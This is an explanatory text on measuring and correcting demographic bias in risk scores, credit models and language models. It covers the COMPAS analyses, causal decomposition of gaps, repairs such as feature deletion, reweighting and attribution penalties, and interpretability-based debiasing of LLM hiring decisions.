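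These error rates are calculated from counts and do not explain the difference. ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression to the records of 6,172 defendants to predict who would get a medium or high score. The regression included race, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, rearrest within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score, and 77% more likely to get a higher score on a separate scale that predicts violent crime.

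The 45% applies to one reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 who was charged with a felony and had no prior offences and no later arrest. The published coefficients imply that he had an 18% chance of a medium or high score if he was white and a 26% chance if he was Black. With five prior offences, the chances would be 45% and 57%, so the relative difference would fall to about 26%.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued that the age bands had distorted the result. To reconstruct the effect of age, they looked for defendants with no criminal history before the current arrest, whose scores should depend almost entirely on age. These defendants should have the lowest possible scores for their age, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the contribution of age alone.

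That edge was curved. The raw general score, before its conversion to a scale of 1 to 10, fell by 0.056 points per year of age up to about 33, by 0.033 up to about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score fell much faster among the young, by 0.205 points per year up to about 22. Three broad age bands fit such curves poorly, especially at young ages.

This matters for race because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint of the same paper. ProPublica's regression puts both ages in the middle band, so it treats them as equal, but the reconstructed curve gives a 27-year-old about 0.34 more points than a 33-year-old. Some of that difference can then end up in the coefficient for race.

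Rudin and colleagues next subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.533 to 0.524 for a random forest. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion may be too reassuring, because a small gain in accuracy can accompany a noticeable average difference between groups. If the two groups were the same size and race were unrelated to the other features, the linear model's improvement would correspond to a gap of about 0.2 points. On the reconstructed curve, that is roughly the effect of a four-year age difference for a young defendant.

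The reconstruction also rests on assumptions that outsiders cannot check. It assumes that each part of the score adds to the total separately and that, at most ages, someone has the lowest possible value on every part. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use. In their reply to critics, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they reported that Northpointe had called the straight-line formula in its guide for practitioners an informal description. They took this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, not charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link with criminal history, which weakens their earlier finding that it mattered little.

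Both teams explained a substitute for COMPAS they had built from partial data. Rudin and colleagues point out that an accurate substitute that uses race does not prove that COMPAS uses it, since race is correlated with age and criminal history. By the same reasoning, an equally accurate substitute without race does not prove that COMPAS contains no proxies for race. Comparing several substitutes can show how uncertain these conclusions are, but determining whether COMPAS uses race or its proxies would require the formula and the full questionnaire.

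This criticism does not invalidate ProPublica's error rates, which do not depend on how COMPAS treats age. But age differences alone can produce a substantial gap in errors. Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts rearrest only for people aged 24 or under. It wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants, roughly half the 21-point gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS. Whether courts should punish defendants for being young is a moral question.

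Both analyses also measured reoffending by arrests or charges, so they have the same problem as the hospital's cost target if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that fairness papers routinely use these records as a benchmark without accounting for such complexities in criminal justice.

### Splitting a gap by cause

A regression estimates how scores differ by race among people who match on the recorded features, but it does not show how race came to be connected with those features. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) proposed dividing a racial gap according to the causal routes that connect race with the decision.

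The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use one with four variables, namely race, birthplace, prior record and risk score. Three kinds of route connect race with the score:

- **Direct:** an arrow runs straight from race to the score.
- **Indirect:** race affects the prior record, for example because judges treat the same act more harshly, and the record affects the score.
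- **Spurious:** birthplace is connected with race through historical segregation and also affects the score. Race does not cause this part of the gap.

The method moves from one group to the other in steps. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a tool labels 50% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants high-risk.

| Whose rate | High-risk | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 30% | | |
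| Black defendants, if they had been white | 36% | +6 | Spurious |
| The same, but with the prior records they actually have | 46% | +10 | Indirect |
| Black defendants as they are | 50% | +4 | Direct |

Only the top and bottom rates are observable. The two in between are counterfactual, meaning that they describe what would have happened if something had been different. In symbols, a₀ stands for white, a₁ for Black, y for a high-risk label and W for the prior record. The term y(a₀) is the label a person would get if their race were a₀, and y(a₀, W(a₁)) is the label if only their record were what it would be under a₁. The three effects are:

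SE = P(y(a₀) | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

IE = P(y(a₀, W(a₁)) | a₁) − P(y(a₀) | a₁)

DE = P(y(a₀, W(a₁)) | a₁) − P(y | a₁)

The whole gap is SE + IE − DE, here 6 + 10 − (−4) = 20 points. DE is subtracted because it measures the change from removing the direct route. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds the check that each effect must be zero if the graph contains no route of that kind.

Direct and spurious effects can offset each other, as features' contributions to a gap can. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small hiring example with a direct effect of one sixth against women and a spurious effect of one sixth in their favour.

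This division measures something different from SHAP's. SHAP might assign 12 of the 20 points to prior record, because records differ and the tool uses them. The causal method estimates how much of the difference in records results from race, which requires outside knowledge.

The most demanding requirement is a correct graph. If someone reverses or omits an arrow between two variables, the analysis assigns points to the wrong effect. Calculating exact effects usually also requires that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables. Childhood poverty, for example, might affect both a defendant's record and their answers to the questionnaire. The data must also contain comparable people in each group. If nobody from a certain birthplace is white, the records cannot show how a white person from there would score.

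"Direct" means only that the effect bypasses the intermediate variables in the causal graph. COMPAS uses questionnaire answers that are missing from ProPublica's data, so an effect that runs through those answers would look direct to someone analyzing that data. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that confirming there is no direct effect requires access to the model. An auditor with access can change the recorded race and check whether the score changes, without a causal graph.

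Later work deals with the missing information by calculating a range instead of a single number. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives upper and lower limits for each of the three effects when there are unmeasured common causes. Rho and colleagues use software to find all the graphs that fit the data, discard those that contradict expert knowledge, and simulate many possible hidden factors for each remaining graph.

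On the COMPAS data, they found a positive spurious effect of being African-American and a direct effect of age that lowers older people's scores. These results are broadly consistent with Rudin and colleagues' conclusion that much of the racial gap arises through other characteristics, but they are not independent confirmation because both studies rely on records ProPublica collected.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) developed the framework further in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, and *Fair Enough?* (2023) draws a trade-off from their work. Effects for individuals can reveal differences that cancel out in a group average, but the narrower the group, the less likely the data alone are to determine those effects.

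Someone must also judge which effects are fair. At the University of California, Berkeley, women were admitted less often than men but applied more to departments that rejected most applicants. Department choice is an indirect route from sex to admission, and Grabowicz and colleagues note that the process was judged legal. They object that methods of this kind usually don't limit how much influence can pass through a route once someone has declared it fair. A lender could then declare neighbourhood a fair route and practise redlining, refusing loans to whole districts because of who lives there.

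### Searching for the subgroups behind a gap

Averages for a whole population can also hide causes that operate in only part of it. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Fariha and colleagues, 2025) presents ExDis, a program that searches for subgroups where this happens. The user supplies a dataset, a causal graph, two groups to compare and an outcome such as pay. ExDis returns a short list of subgroups, each with a factor that affects the two groups differently within that subgroup.

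ExDis first collects candidate subgroups that are large enough to matter. Within each subgroup, it looks for the factor whose estimated effect differs most between the compared groups. It then picks a small set of strong explanations whose subgroups do not overlap much. Finding the best possible set would take too long on large datasets, so ExDis builds the set one explanation at a time.

In a survey of software workers, for example, analysts earned $106,000 on average and back-end developers $96,000. Among White workers aged 25 to 34, the program estimated that six to eight years of coding experience raised pay by $44,000 for analysts and by only $10,000 for developers. An auditor could use the same search on a lender's approvals to find where a gap between two racial groups is widest and which factors widen it there.

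ExDis takes the causal graph as given and assumes that the data include every common cause of the factor and the outcome. If better-paid analysts also tend to live in expensive cities and the survey omits location, the $44,000 could be partly due to location. As in a search for combined proxies, an auditor should also check the results on new data.

The factor the program finds may account for little of the gap. In a health insurance example, 65% of manual workers born abroad had coverage, compared with 84% of everyone born abroad. The program identified an income between $25,000 and $55,000 as a factor, which raised coverage by 2 points for the manual workers and lowered it by 1 point for the wider group. That income range would narrow the gap by about 3 points, leaving most of the 19 points unexplained.

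## Correcting the model once a cause has been found

In the invented loan data, credit history accounted for 2.0 points of the 4.2-point gap between the two groups. If the lender deletes credit history and retrains the model, the gap is still 3.1 points, more than the 2.2 the lender might expect from subtracting credit history's share.

### Deleting the feature

With income in tens of thousands of dollars and career gaps in years, the retrained formula is:

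score = 3 × income − 4 × career gap

| Feature | Difference between the groups | Contribution before deletion | Contribution after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 2.0 | none |
| Career gap | 0.4 years | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Both remaining weights grew because income and career gaps help to predict the missing credit history. In these data, an extra $10,000 of income goes with one more year of credit history, and an extra year of career gap goes with one year less. Each year of credit history used to be worth one point, so retraining adds one more point for each $10,000 of income and subtracts one more for each year of career gap. Income and career gaps together predict 0.9 years of the two-year difference in credit history between the groups, so retraining removes only 1.1 of the two points that credit history added to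 the difference in scores between the groups, and 0.9 remain.

The original decomposition correctly described the old model, but it could not predict the effect of deleting a feature and retraining, because retraining changes the other weights. The lender could keep the other weights fixed by removing credit history from the formula without retraining. That would reduce the gap to 2.2 points, but the scores would predict repayment less accurately than the retrained model's.

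*Suppression* means deleting a protected attribute and the features that correlate strongly with it. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes it as a remedy for the proxies that remain when a developer deletes only the attribute. Suppression can remove most or all of a model's features. All three features in the loan formula differ between the groups, so strict suppression would leave the lender with no features to score.

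In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) tested deleting features from models, using American credit records. Companies that sell explanation tools listed the ten features that contributed most to disparities in several credit models, then recommended ways to make the models fairer. Two of the recommendations were to drop the features most closely related to the disparities. This did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the models considerably less accurate.

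Wrong diagnoses are unlikely to be the whole reason, because FinRegLab, the non-profit that ran the study with Stanford researchers, found that some tools reliably identified the features that mattered for fair-lending analysis. A more likely reason is that the largest models had hundreds of features from credit reports, so they had many substitutes for any feature the companies deleted.

According to the full white paper by Blattner and Spiess (2023), *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the data supplier hid the names of some features, so the companies could not properly judge which ones had a sensible link to creditworthiness. A lender that knows its own data might choose better features to delete.

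### Dropping features in turn

Deletion usually costs some accuracy. Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020), in *LIMEOUT*, tried to avoid this cost by combining several models, each with different features missing. Their method, LimeOut, has three steps:

1. Explain a varied selection of predictions with LIME and combine the results into a list of the model's ten most important features.
2. If the list includes two or more features that the user considers sensitive, train one model without each of them and another without all of them.
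3. Average the predictions of these models.

On the Adult census records, a logistic regression was 82.65% accurate, and its ten most important features included race, sex and marital status. Deleting all three reduced accuracy to 81.97%, while LimeOut's average of four models raised it to 84.18%. In the average, LIME's attribution to sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48, and race and marital status were no longer among the top ten features. On German credit records, deleting three sensitive features cut accuracy from 74.67% to 69%, but the average kept it at 74.67%.

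Averaging alone could explain much of the fall in attributions. With three sensitive features, LimeOut averages four models, and two of them still use any given sensitive feature. This would roughly halve that feature's attribution even if nothing else changed. In the German data, the attribution to being a foreign worker fell by about half, from 5.40 to 2.59. The final decision still depends on the features that the user wanted to exclude, so a court could still regard it as disparate treatment.

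Bhargava and colleagues judged fairness by the attributions alone, without comparing outcomes between groups, so their results don't show whether any disparity shrank. When they applied LimeOut to a random forest on the Adult records, the attribution to relationship, a strong proxy for sex, rose from 0.22 to 0.41, which is a sign of substitution. They also acknowledge that LimeOut does nothing when only one sensitive feature is on the list.

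### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

Some proxies, such as length of credit history, are worth keeping because they also predict the outcome. Sharma suggests changing the values of such a feature so that it reveals less about which group a person belongs to. For example, a lender could cap credit history at 15 years so that a very long history no longer identifies older applicants.

Sharma's general method trains a second model, the adjuster, which calculates a correction for each person from the other features and adds it to the proxy. The adjuster tries to minimise this quantity:

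(highest share of group members in any range)² + λ × (average squared correction)

The first term is the square of the measure from Sharma's proxy test. The second term discourages large corrections, and a smaller λ allows larger ones. The lender needs to know or estimate people's groups to train the adjuster, but not to score new applicants.

Sharma tried this on Californian census records, where the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The proxy test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to it. The table shows the results with a neural network as the adjuster. The AUC measures how well the model ranks high earners above low earners.

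| Version of education | Highest share of the group in any range | AUC gain over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 0.195 | −0.0003 |
| Deleted | 0.114 | 0 |

These adjusted versions kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Deletion lowered the AUC only slightly here, from 0.896 to 0.887. In simulations with more useful proxies, deletion lowered the AUC by four or five points, and adjustment prevented 68% to 90% of that loss.

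The method has a weakness that these figures do not show. The adjuster calculates its correction from features that the main model also receives, so a flexible enough model could subtract the correction and recover the original value. The adjusted feature reveals less than before on its own, but combined with the other features it contains exactly the same information. Random noise cannot be undone in this way, which may partly explain why it reduced accuracy more.

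Sharma's proxy test checks one feature at a time, so it would not detect this. An auditor could instead try to predict each person's group from the finished model's attributions, as Mougan and colleagues do. Sharma's experiments also measure only how much the feature reveals and the model's accuracy, not whether the gap between groups narrows.

### Removing only the protected attribute's influence

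Grabowicz and colleagues aim to remove the influence of the protected attribute while leaving the influence of every other feature as it was. Their method starts, perhaps surprisingly, by giving the model the protected attribute:

1. Train the model on all the features, including the protected attribute. Any penalty that past decision-makers imposed on a group can then attach to the attribute itself instead of to a proxy.
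2. Score each new applicant once as a member of each group, and average the results, weighting each by that group's share of the population.

In symbols, if f(x, z) is the first model's score for someone with features x in group z, the new score is Σ P(z) × f(x, z), where the sum runs over the groups.

Suppose a lender's loan officers used to take five points off every woman's score, and half the applicants are women. A model trained on those scores learns this penalty. The lender then uses the model to score each applicant once as a man and once as a woman and takes the average, which doesn't require knowing the applicant's actual sex. This subtracts 2.5 points from everybody, so otherwise identical men and women get the same score, and the weights of the other features don't change.

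Grabowicz and colleagues defined success as keeping the combined SHAP values of the other features the same as in the first model, and they proved that averaging achieves this. They also trained models to preserve each feature's SHAP value separately, with very similar results. In their simulations, averaging produced smaller differences between groups than deleting the protected attribute did.

This method corrects only the direct use of the protected attribute. In the invented loan data, if group membership doesn't help predict repayment once the three features are known, averaging changes nothing and the gap stays at 4.2 points.

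Averaging also does not correct features that discrimination has already distorted. If employers underpay women, for example, their lower salaries affect their credit scores. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend correcting the salary first, by modelling it from job skills and sex and then averaging out sex, before correcting the credit model. They warn that a company that skips the first step would still discriminate indirectly. Averaging cannot fix a badly chosen target, such as the hospital algorithm's use of cost to measure medical need.

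### Repairs that create new discrimination

Grabowicz and colleagues also found that several established fairness methods create what they call induced discrimination. This occurs when a correction changes how strongly an ordinary feature affects decisions because that feature is associated with a protected attribute. Deleting race from a model can do this by shifting weight to neighbourhood, and so can training a model to meet a fairness standard.

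They demonstrated this with simulated data that contained no discrimination. The outcome depended on one relevant feature, which had a correlation of 0.5 with group membership. A second feature had no effect on the outcome, but the researchers gradually increased its correlation with group membership. As that correlation rose, models trained under fairness constraints gave the irrelevant feature more influence.

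The constraint limits the gap between the groups' results, and using the relevant feature widens that gap. If using the irrelevant feature narrows it, the model can rely more on the relevant feature and predict more accurately while still meeting the constraint.

For instance, a lender might have to approve men and women at the same rate without using sex as an input, although the men in its data have higher incomes. It could equalize the rates by awarding points for a shopping habit that is more common among women. Women without the habit would then lose out to women with it, for a reason unrelated to repaying loans. Grabowicz and colleagues cite an earlier warning that such methods could harm women with short hair.

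Other methods closed the gap by using the protected attribute directly. In the simulation without discrimination, they treated people with the same relevant qualifications differently because of their group, which Grabowicz and colleagues call reverse discrimination. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) found that its own fairness method increased the relative SHAP importance of race on the COMPAS records.

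On COMPAS, German credit and Adult data, most of the established methods produced smaller demographic parity differences than averaging did. But they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of features closely associated with it, and they were significantly less accurate. The COMPAS comparison is somewhat artificial, because the researchers increased the racial bias by removing 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended. Also, all the underlying models were simple logistic regressions.

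Calling the side effect "discrimination" assumes that the features originally had the right influence. That assumption is reasonable in the simulation, where the researchers knew the true rule. With real records, a feature may have a large weight because the outcomes are biased, and reducing that weight could be an improvement. Attributions show which weights a repair changed, but someone still has to decide whether each change is justified.

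### Penalising differences in attributions

A developer can also include attributions in the quantity that a model minimises during training. The choice of attribution matters. When Begley and colleagues penalised only the influence of recorded sex, the gap between men and women barely changed. Özbulak and colleagues instead penalise differences between groups in the contribution of every feature, together with the difference in the final output:

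loss = prediction error + λ₁ × (gap in outputs) + λ₂ × (gaps in attributions)

Both gaps are calculated among people with the same true diagnosis. The last term adds up the absolute values of the features' gaps, so an advantage in one feature can't cancel a disadvantage in another. Each attribution is a number in the network's last layer times its weight, so the penalty takes little computation.

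Özbulak and colleagues tested this on skin photographs, comparing men and women, and on eye scans for glaucoma, comparing Asian, Black and White patients. They trained 960 models using three existing penalties on outputs, with and without the attribution penalty. Adding the attribution penalty reduced the gap in error rates between groups by 9.0% (from 7.20 to 6.55 percentage points, on the eye scans) to 38.7% (from 5.99 to 3.67 points, on the skin images). Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for sick and healthy people, changed by at most 0.4 points.

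However, the comparison gave the combined methods an advantage. Özbulak and colleagues tried 25 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ for each combined method but only five values of λ₁ for each penalty on outputs alone. They then calculated these reductions using the setting for each method that did best on the test images. With five times as many settings to choose from, the combined methods would probably have looked somewhat better even if the attribution penalty did nothing. The combined methods also did better in a separate comparison of the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, but the extra settings help there too. A fairer test would try the same number of settings for every method and measure the chosen models on new images.

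### Repairs that need no explanation

A developer can also reduce a gap without knowing which features cause it, by reweighting the past cases so that some count more than others in training. In the table of invented applicants at the start of this subject, 70 of the 100 people in group A would repay, and 50 of the 100 in group B. The lender can give each repayer a weight of 0.86 in group A and 1.2 in group B, and each defaulter a weight of 1.33 in group A and 0.8 in group B. In the weighted data, 60% of each group repays, so proxies for the group are less useful for predicting repayment.

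*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared ways to repair models using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Although none of the original models used sensitive attributes, a logistic regression gave a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group favourable decisions at 0.67 times the rate of others. A neural network was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but its ratio was worse, at 0.58.

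Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85, above the 0.8 rule of thumb, and lowered AUC by 1.1 points. Adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output and the first model is penalised when those predictions are correct, raised the ratio to 0.84. With an AUC of 0.765, the corrected model was more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression, the easiest of the models to interpret, and its decisions were more equal.

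Reweighting did less well in the American study. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* reports that automated searches for fairer models beat both feature deletion and reweighting. One of these searches added a measure of disparity to the training objective and varied its weight, which gave the lender a choice of models with different balances of accuracy and fairness. Another tried many combinations of features and settings without using protected attributes, and left a separate compliance team to compare the results. No search was best for every model and measure of fairness.

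One lender's data can't show how often reweighting works, and the American study tested only one company's version of it. Still, the two studies together give lenders good reason to try repairs to the whole model before deleting individual features. *The Fair Lending Model* found that American lenders differ widely in how they search for less discriminatory models.

A diagnosis is still useful when the fault lies outside the model. Suppose a lender's records understate women's income. Reweighting might equalise approvals, but the records would still be wrong, and the women whose income was most understated would still be worse off than they should be. If an attribution leads the lender to check the records, the lender can correct them.

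### Checking the repair on fresh data

The lender should test a repair on people whose records were not used to train the model or choose the repair. Otherwise, a repair may seem better than it is because its measured gap was small by chance. Suppose every candidate repair leaves a true gap of 5 points, and measurements of the gap have independent random errors of about 1 point. The smallest of five measurements will be about 3.8 points on average, and the smallest of 25 will be about 3.0. Measuring the chosen repair again on new people would give 5 points on average.

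The new people should preferably include a different mix of applicants, because a repair may depend on the make-up of the training data. Blattner and colleagues ran this check with a second dataset, and the automated searches still worked well.

A correction can narrow the gap between groups while making the model useless. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained models to predict urinary tract infections with similar error rates for Black children and other children. Their neural network narrowed the gap by predicting almost no infections in either group, and the share of infected children it detected fell from 53% to about 1%. Its overall accuracy fell only from 75% to 64% because most of the children were not infected. An auditor therefore needs to check each kind of error separately for each group.

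The same study shows that old explanations may not apply to a repaired model. Feature rankings by SHAP value hardly changed for logistic regression, but for the neural networks, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.61 on the infection data and 0.67 on the COMPAS data. The lender therefore has to recalculate any reasons it gives to applicants. The new attributions also cannot replace a comparison of outcomes.

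The auditor also has to check whether the gap that remains after deleting a feature could be due to chance. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes a test for this. It measures how unevenly the errors of the model without the feature are spread across groups, then shuffles people's group labels many times and repeats the measurement. If the difference is much larger with the real labels than with nearly all the shuffled ones, deleting the feature has not eliminated the disparity.

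The opposite result is less conclusive in a small sample. With 100 new applicants in each group, the 14-point approval gap from the invented counts would have a margin of error of about 13 points. A repair that halved the gap could easily appear to have removed it or to have had no effect. With 2,500 applicants in each group, the margin would be less than 3 points.

New records can also have the same faults as the old ones. A hospital that tested its corrected algorithm against the next year's costs would still be measuring spending instead of illness. A lender can't fully check its error rates until it has approved some applicants like those its old model refused and seen whether they repay.

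## Finding and removing bias inside language models

Unlike a loan table, which has separate columns for income and credit history, a job application, a doctor's note or an online comment is free text. A language model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution method scores how much each token contributed to the model's output. An auditor can then check the scores for words such as "she" or "Muslim". Researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes between reading the text and answering for signs that it has inferred a person's race or sex.

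### Attributions on words

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested attributions on hate speech detection, in which a model labels online comments as toxic or not. They used two public collections, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and kept comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

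The researchers compared 16 variants of explanation methods on five models. BERT and RoBERTa are encoder models, which read a whole text at once. The researchers trained these two on labelled comments. Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, as chatbots do. The researchers simply asked these three whether each comment was toxic.

To measure the unfairness of a prediction, they swapped the group words and ran the model again. If changing "Black" to "white" lowers the probability of the predicted label from 70% to 60%, the unfairness is 10 percentage points. They then checked whether group words had larger attributions in the more unfair predictions. The table shows the correlations between attribution size and unfairness for race on Civil Comments.

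| Method | How it scores a word | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Change in the output after hiding the word | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, overall size | How sharply the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent the word | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, average | The same, but positive and negative responses can cancel | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Attention | How heavily the model draws on the word while processing the text | 0.62 | 0.14 |
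| Kernel SHAP | Estimated Shapley value | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods identified biased predictions fairly well, but Kernel SHAP, the tested method most familiar to auditors of loan models, was almost useless on Qwen3-4B. A method's general faithfulness to the model did not indicate how well it would identify bias. DecompX was the best at finding the words that BERT's predictions depended on, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40.

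The test is somewhat circular, because occlusion and the unfairness measure both alter group words, one by hiding them and the other by replacing them. An auditor with a list of group words could skip the explanation and swap the words directly, which takes one or two extra runs of the model. Neither approach catches bias that doesn't depend on those words. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hate speech detectors are biased against African-American English, which people can write without naming any group.

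Asking the model about its own bias was a much worse way to find unfair predictions than using gradient attributions. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B whether racial stereotypes had influenced its predictions, it answered yes for 86 of 4,000, and those 86 were less unfair on average than the rest (0.07 points against 2.59). The half of the predictions with the largest gradient attributions on group words averaged 5.02 points of unfairness, and the other half averaged 0.09.

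Attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest model. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder model and four of each decoder model, most of them with some correction for bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution on group words in a validation set (comments set aside for comparing models), then compared this ranking with how unfair the versions were on new comments. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler approach of measuring unfairness on the validation set, which ranked the decoder versions perfectly.

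The simpler validation measure has an advantage because it measures the same quantity on similar comments. Attributions measure it indirectly, and Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting for bias also changes the attributions. A large attribution can therefore help identify the more biased of two predictions by one model, but not necessarily the more biased of two models. However, the validation measure worked only for word swaps. Neither it nor the attributions predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance.

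Attributions helped reduce bias during training. The researchers added a penalty on the attributions of group words, and chose its strength by checking both accuracy and fairness on the validation set. With one attribution method, integrated gradients, the gap between racial groups in the share of toxic comments that BERT missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But with the same method, the gap in false alarms rose from 1.0 points without the penalty to at least 3.3 with it.

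A comment may contain fewer substitutes for its group words than Begley and colleagues' income model had for recorded sex. Even so, a typical attribution penalty reduced unfairness on race swaps less (to 1.47 points) than training on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped (to 0.55), which needs no explanations. Combining the two methods brought this unfairness close to zero in a preliminary test.

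### Concepts in a model's activations

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list in each layer. A concept such as a person's sex often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can find this direction by running the model on texts about women and texts about men, averaging the activations for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. The position of a new activation along this direction indicates how strongly the model represents the person as female or male.

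This method finds only concepts that the researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, can turn up others. It approximates an activation x as:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each v is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is the strength of that direction in this activation. Training penalises the total strength as well as the error, so only a few directions are active for any token. Each direction is an internal feature rather than an input such as income. Researchers name it by reading the texts in which it is most active.

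A feature's description can be wrong for an auditor's data. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied an internal feature that a public catalogue describes as references to vehicle repairs, but in hospital notes it was active on heart-valve replacements.

Researchers can remove an internal feature by setting its strength to zero, or amplify it, which they call steering. If either change alters the model's answer, the model can use that feature as well as represent it. Removing a feature is also more selective than retraining the model to behave better. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) points out that retraining alters all the weights without distinguishing those that encode bias from those that support general abilities.

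### A biased occupation classifier

The clearest success comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used a small language model with 70 million parameters to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label the biographies correctly by detecting sex alone.

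The researchers found 67 internal features that affected the classifier's accuracy and read examples of each. They removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, including one that promoted language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches the person's sex | Correct profession in the worst of the four groups |
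|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 internal features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the same biased biographies did not bring the bias back. In the loan model, the remaining features had partly replaced credit history after the lender deleted it. Here the researchers removed most of the features that affected the model's predictions, which probably left few substitutes for sex. They also needed no biographies of male nurses or female professors to make the correction, which is useful when an employer's records contain almost none.

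The task was easy because nursing and university teaching have distinct vocabularies and a reader can tell which words belong to the job. The autoencoders also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and some information about sex could remain there.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried removing bias from larger models on a more realistic task. They asked language models whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs, using real résumés and changing only the names. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In this simple setup, interview rates differed by race by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models they tested.

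The gaps grew when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from the company description.

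Deleting names did not remove the bias. The researchers added membership of a university alumni network to anonymous résumés. The university was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly White, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities, so the university probably served as a proxy for race, although it could also signal prestige or other qualities.

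To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and sex from a separate set of invented scenarios. They then moved every activation to a neutral point on each direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If texts with White names average 3 on the race direction and texts with Black names average 1, the edit sets every activation's position along that direction to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

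After this edit, the gaps, including those caused by the universities, were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer needs access to the activations to make the edit, so one that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the provider.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Nguyen and Tan gave two small models invented profiles of university and job applicants. One model, Gemma 2B, favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, so an auditor can't assume that every language model is biased in the same direction.

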